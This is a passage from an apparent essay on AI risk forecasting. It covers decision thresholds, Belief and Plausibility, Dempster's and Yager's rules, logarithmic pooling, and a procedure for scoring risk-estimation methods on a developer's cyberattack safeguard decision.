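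A decision not to act also implies a probability. Friedman (2019) argues in *War and Chance* that nobody can support a foreign policy decision without believing that its chances of success are high enough for the expected benefits to exceed the costs. A developer that rejects a safeguard worth adopting at any risk above 2% is acting as if the risk were below 2%, whether or not anyone has written the number down. A government that decides against restricting AI is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the restriction.

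Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, applies this to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast.

Leaving the number out can also do harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. According to Friedman, the officer who wrote the report meant the phrase as a warning and later put the odds of success at about three in ten, but President Kennedy took the phrase as an endorsement.

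Numbers also make mistakes easier to find than phrases like "very unlikely" do. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, would raise it to one in 1,000 after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in 1,000 is one in 100,000, ten times the overall estimate.

The reply doesn't make the estimates more reliable. A decision shows only whether somebody treats the risk as above or below the threshold, and they can be wrong. The reply also leaves open who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, which is a defensible political principle. One can apply it by setting a higher threshold for restrictions than for voluntary measures, but somebody must still judge whether the risk is above that threshold.

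In practice, the disagreement is about the expensive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives more weight to the prospect of rapid AI progress, but it also recommends evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research as robust investments.

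The objection is also much weaker for the developer's question. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may be useful to companies. Cyberattacks also have a reference class. Forecasters can estimate the frequency of large attacks from the many small ones, as they can with asteroids, although AI may change the pattern.

### Alternatives to a single probability

In April 2011, President Obama asked advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Friedman reports that their answers ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and that Obama found the discussion confusing. Part of the trouble is that a probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that it doesn't need to. He says that 50% is the right answer both for a fair coin and for a two-way outcome you know nothing about, and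 that anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Your Belief that a roll will show a star counts only the side you know has one, so it is 1/6, or 17%. The Plausibility counts all four sides that could have a star, so it is 4/6, or 67%. If you had to give a single probability, you might go by the three sides you had seen and say 1/3.

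An expert can report the same information as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). Suppose the developer asks the panel and the crowd for these numbers and gets the following:

| | Panel | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of an attack (Belief) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
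| Certainty of no attack | 7.2% | 99.7% |
| Ignorance | 92.5% | 0% |
| Plausibility | 92.8% | 0.3% |
| Probability | 4% | 0.3% |

The two groups have the same Belief, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 13. They disagree about the evidence against an attack. The crowd is sure something will prevent one, while the panel doesn't know whether anything will. The developer should therefore ask the crowd what it expects to prevent an attack, and test whether it would. More red-teaming to show that Model M can write attack code would not address the disagreement.

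The three numbers are less useful for making the decision. Almost anything is plausible if people know little about it, so a developer that compared Plausibility with a 2% threshold would buy nearly every safeguard. A developer that used Belief instead would buy very few. The probability is still the right figure to compare with the threshold, and the level of ignorance helps show whether more research is worthwhile.

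Combining the numbers is also difficult. Lohn describes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, and their evidence is independent, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, the result depends on how the conflict between them is handled. Dempster's rule drops the conflicting part and rescales what remains, which gives about 4%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives 3%.

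For the estimates in the table above, Dempster's rule gives a combined probability of 0.28%, lower than either group's estimate. The crowd claimed no ignorance, so its estimate far outweighs the panel's. A group can therefore gain influence by overstating how much it knows, and nobody could tell from the outcome that it had done so. Lohn lets analysts discount a source they consider unreliable. If the developer treats the crowd as 30% reliable, the combined figure rises to 0.83%, but there is no more evidence for the 30% than for the original estimates.

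Lohn recommends a different calculation, logarithmic pooling, for people who have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. For two plain probabilities with equal weights, it takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 1.1% for the panel and the crowd. The ordinary average of the two is 2.15%, so the choice of formula can determine whether a safeguard with a 2% threshold is worth buying. The ordinary average suits a developer that thinks one group is right but doesn't know which. Lohn accepts that the combination rules can give varied and sometimes paradoxical results, and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice with them.

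A simpler alternative is to use broad probability bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors for an order of magnitude and a record of their assumptions, because precise probabilities for unprecedented events would need data that nobody has. The crowd's estimate would fall in the band from 0.1% to 1%, and the panel's in the band from 1% to 10%. Bands are enough when the threshold lies at the edge of a band or outside all of them. If the threshold is 2%, a risk between 1% and 10% could be above or below it.

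### A procedure for comparing methods

Thresholds and blends let the developer act now. To learn which method to give more weight next time, the developer should take the following steps, starting before the release.

1. Define the event, and write the decision and its threshold next to the definition. The long question about Model M is an example. The common error is to leave a word such as "major" open to interpretation. To detect it, give two colleagues the same ten invented incidents and see whether they count the same ones.

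2. Register a probability from every method, and from a baseline that takes no expertise, with somebody outside the company. Include the assumptions behind each one. Jackson and colleagues suggest revising a risk model when important evidence changes and not only on fixed dates; a revised forecast should go in as a new entry, with the old one left in place. Often only the forecasters give probabilities, while the red team and the evaluators hand in reports. The file then contains four documents and two numbers.

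3. Choose stand-ins for the harm, and explain in writing why a method that predicts them well should also predict the harm (the section on intermediate steps gives the criteria). Working attack code against unpatched flaws is a reasonable choice for Model M. Developers tend to pick whatever they already count, and then the explanation is so general that it would fit any other stand-in just as well. Another bad sign is that one method's own test also serves as the outcome.

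4. Compute the statistical power before collecting outcomes, by simulating the comparison with each method in turn as the correct one. Evaluators with millions of conversations may think they can skip this, although all the conversations came from a few models. If the simulation mostly ends in "no preference" whichever method is correct, the plan is too weak. The developer then needs a commoner stand-in, or should expect to go on blending.

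5. Log near misses from the day of release, along with exposure and the barrier that prevented serious harm. People often record the incidents and forget the exposure. Their count then jumps in the month when the company gains many users or introduces an easier reporting form.

6. Score every method on the date in the plan, with the scoring rule in the plan. It is tempting to score early while a favourite is ahead, or straight after an incident. Readers can spot this if the report's date doesn't match the plan, or if it covers only releases that led to harm. Anyone who wants to check the results earlier should use e-values, which allow for it.

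7. Report "no preference" when that is the result. Many evaluators will want to name a winner anyway, and the sign of a false one is that it changes when they switch from the Brier score to the logarithmic score or leave out a single incident. The opposite error is to present "no preference" as proof that the methods are equally good. A report that makes this mistake usually leaves out the power calculation from step 4.

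If the first year ends without a large attack, comparing the crowd with the panel will almost certainly give a result of "no preference". Equal starting weights would shift to about 51% for the crowd and 49% for the panel, and the blended estimate would fall from 2.15% to just over 2.1%. A developer with a 2% threshold should therefore keep the safeguard for another year.
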